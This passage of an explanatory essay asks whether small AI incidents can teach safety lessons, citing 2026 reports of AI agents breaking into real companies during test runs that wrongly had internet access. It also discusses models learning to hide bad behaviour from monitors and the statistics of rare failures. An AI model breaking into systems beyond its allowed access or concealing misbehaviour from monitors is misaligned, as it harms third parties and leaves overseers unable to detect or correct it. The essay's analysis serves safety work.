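Small incidents might supply the lessons instead, and events in the summer of 2026 offer some evidence of this. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot" and promised stricter network limits and better monitoring, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own tests, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*. He says Anthropic had mistakenly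 given its models internet access in 141,006 test runs, and that in three of these a model broke into a real company.

AI companies can also collect far more data than nuclear engineers ever could, since the nuclear industry has had too few meltdowns for confident statistics. Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company that tried only 1,000 runs would have a 98% chance of seeing none, but one that reviews the records of about 141,000 runs can find rare failures while they are still minor.

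Shah and colleagues add a reason to think such lessons will last. They expect general AI capabilities to improve without large sudden jumps as computation and research effort increase. Developers could then test their safety methods on each generation of models and correct faulty assumptions before the next. This approach could still fail if AI systems begin to automate AI research, because Shah and colleagues think progress might then accelerate so much that people would have very little time to notice problems and react. A treaty that took eight years, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety did, would then come far too late.

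Another objection is that people may draw the wrong lesson from the incidents, or no lesson at all. Mowshowitz complains that many still regarded them as a marketing stunt. He also thinks the most important failure was in the models' alignment, although poor isolation and supervision contributed. A company can close a network connection in an afternoon and may then feel it has solved the problem.

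Concealment is the most serious difficulty. The incidents companies know about involve agents that left evidence, and a more capable agent might leave less. Correcting the behaviour could make concealment worse. Shah and colleagues warn that a model trained to avoid setting off a monitor may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

Companies can learn a lot from small incidents about weak networks, slow warnings and impossible tests, because these cause trouble whether or not a model is trying to deceive anyone. They can learn much less about deception. If reported break-ins fell by 90% next year, the agents might have become better behaved or better at hiding their break-ins, and companies could not tell which from the incident reports alone.
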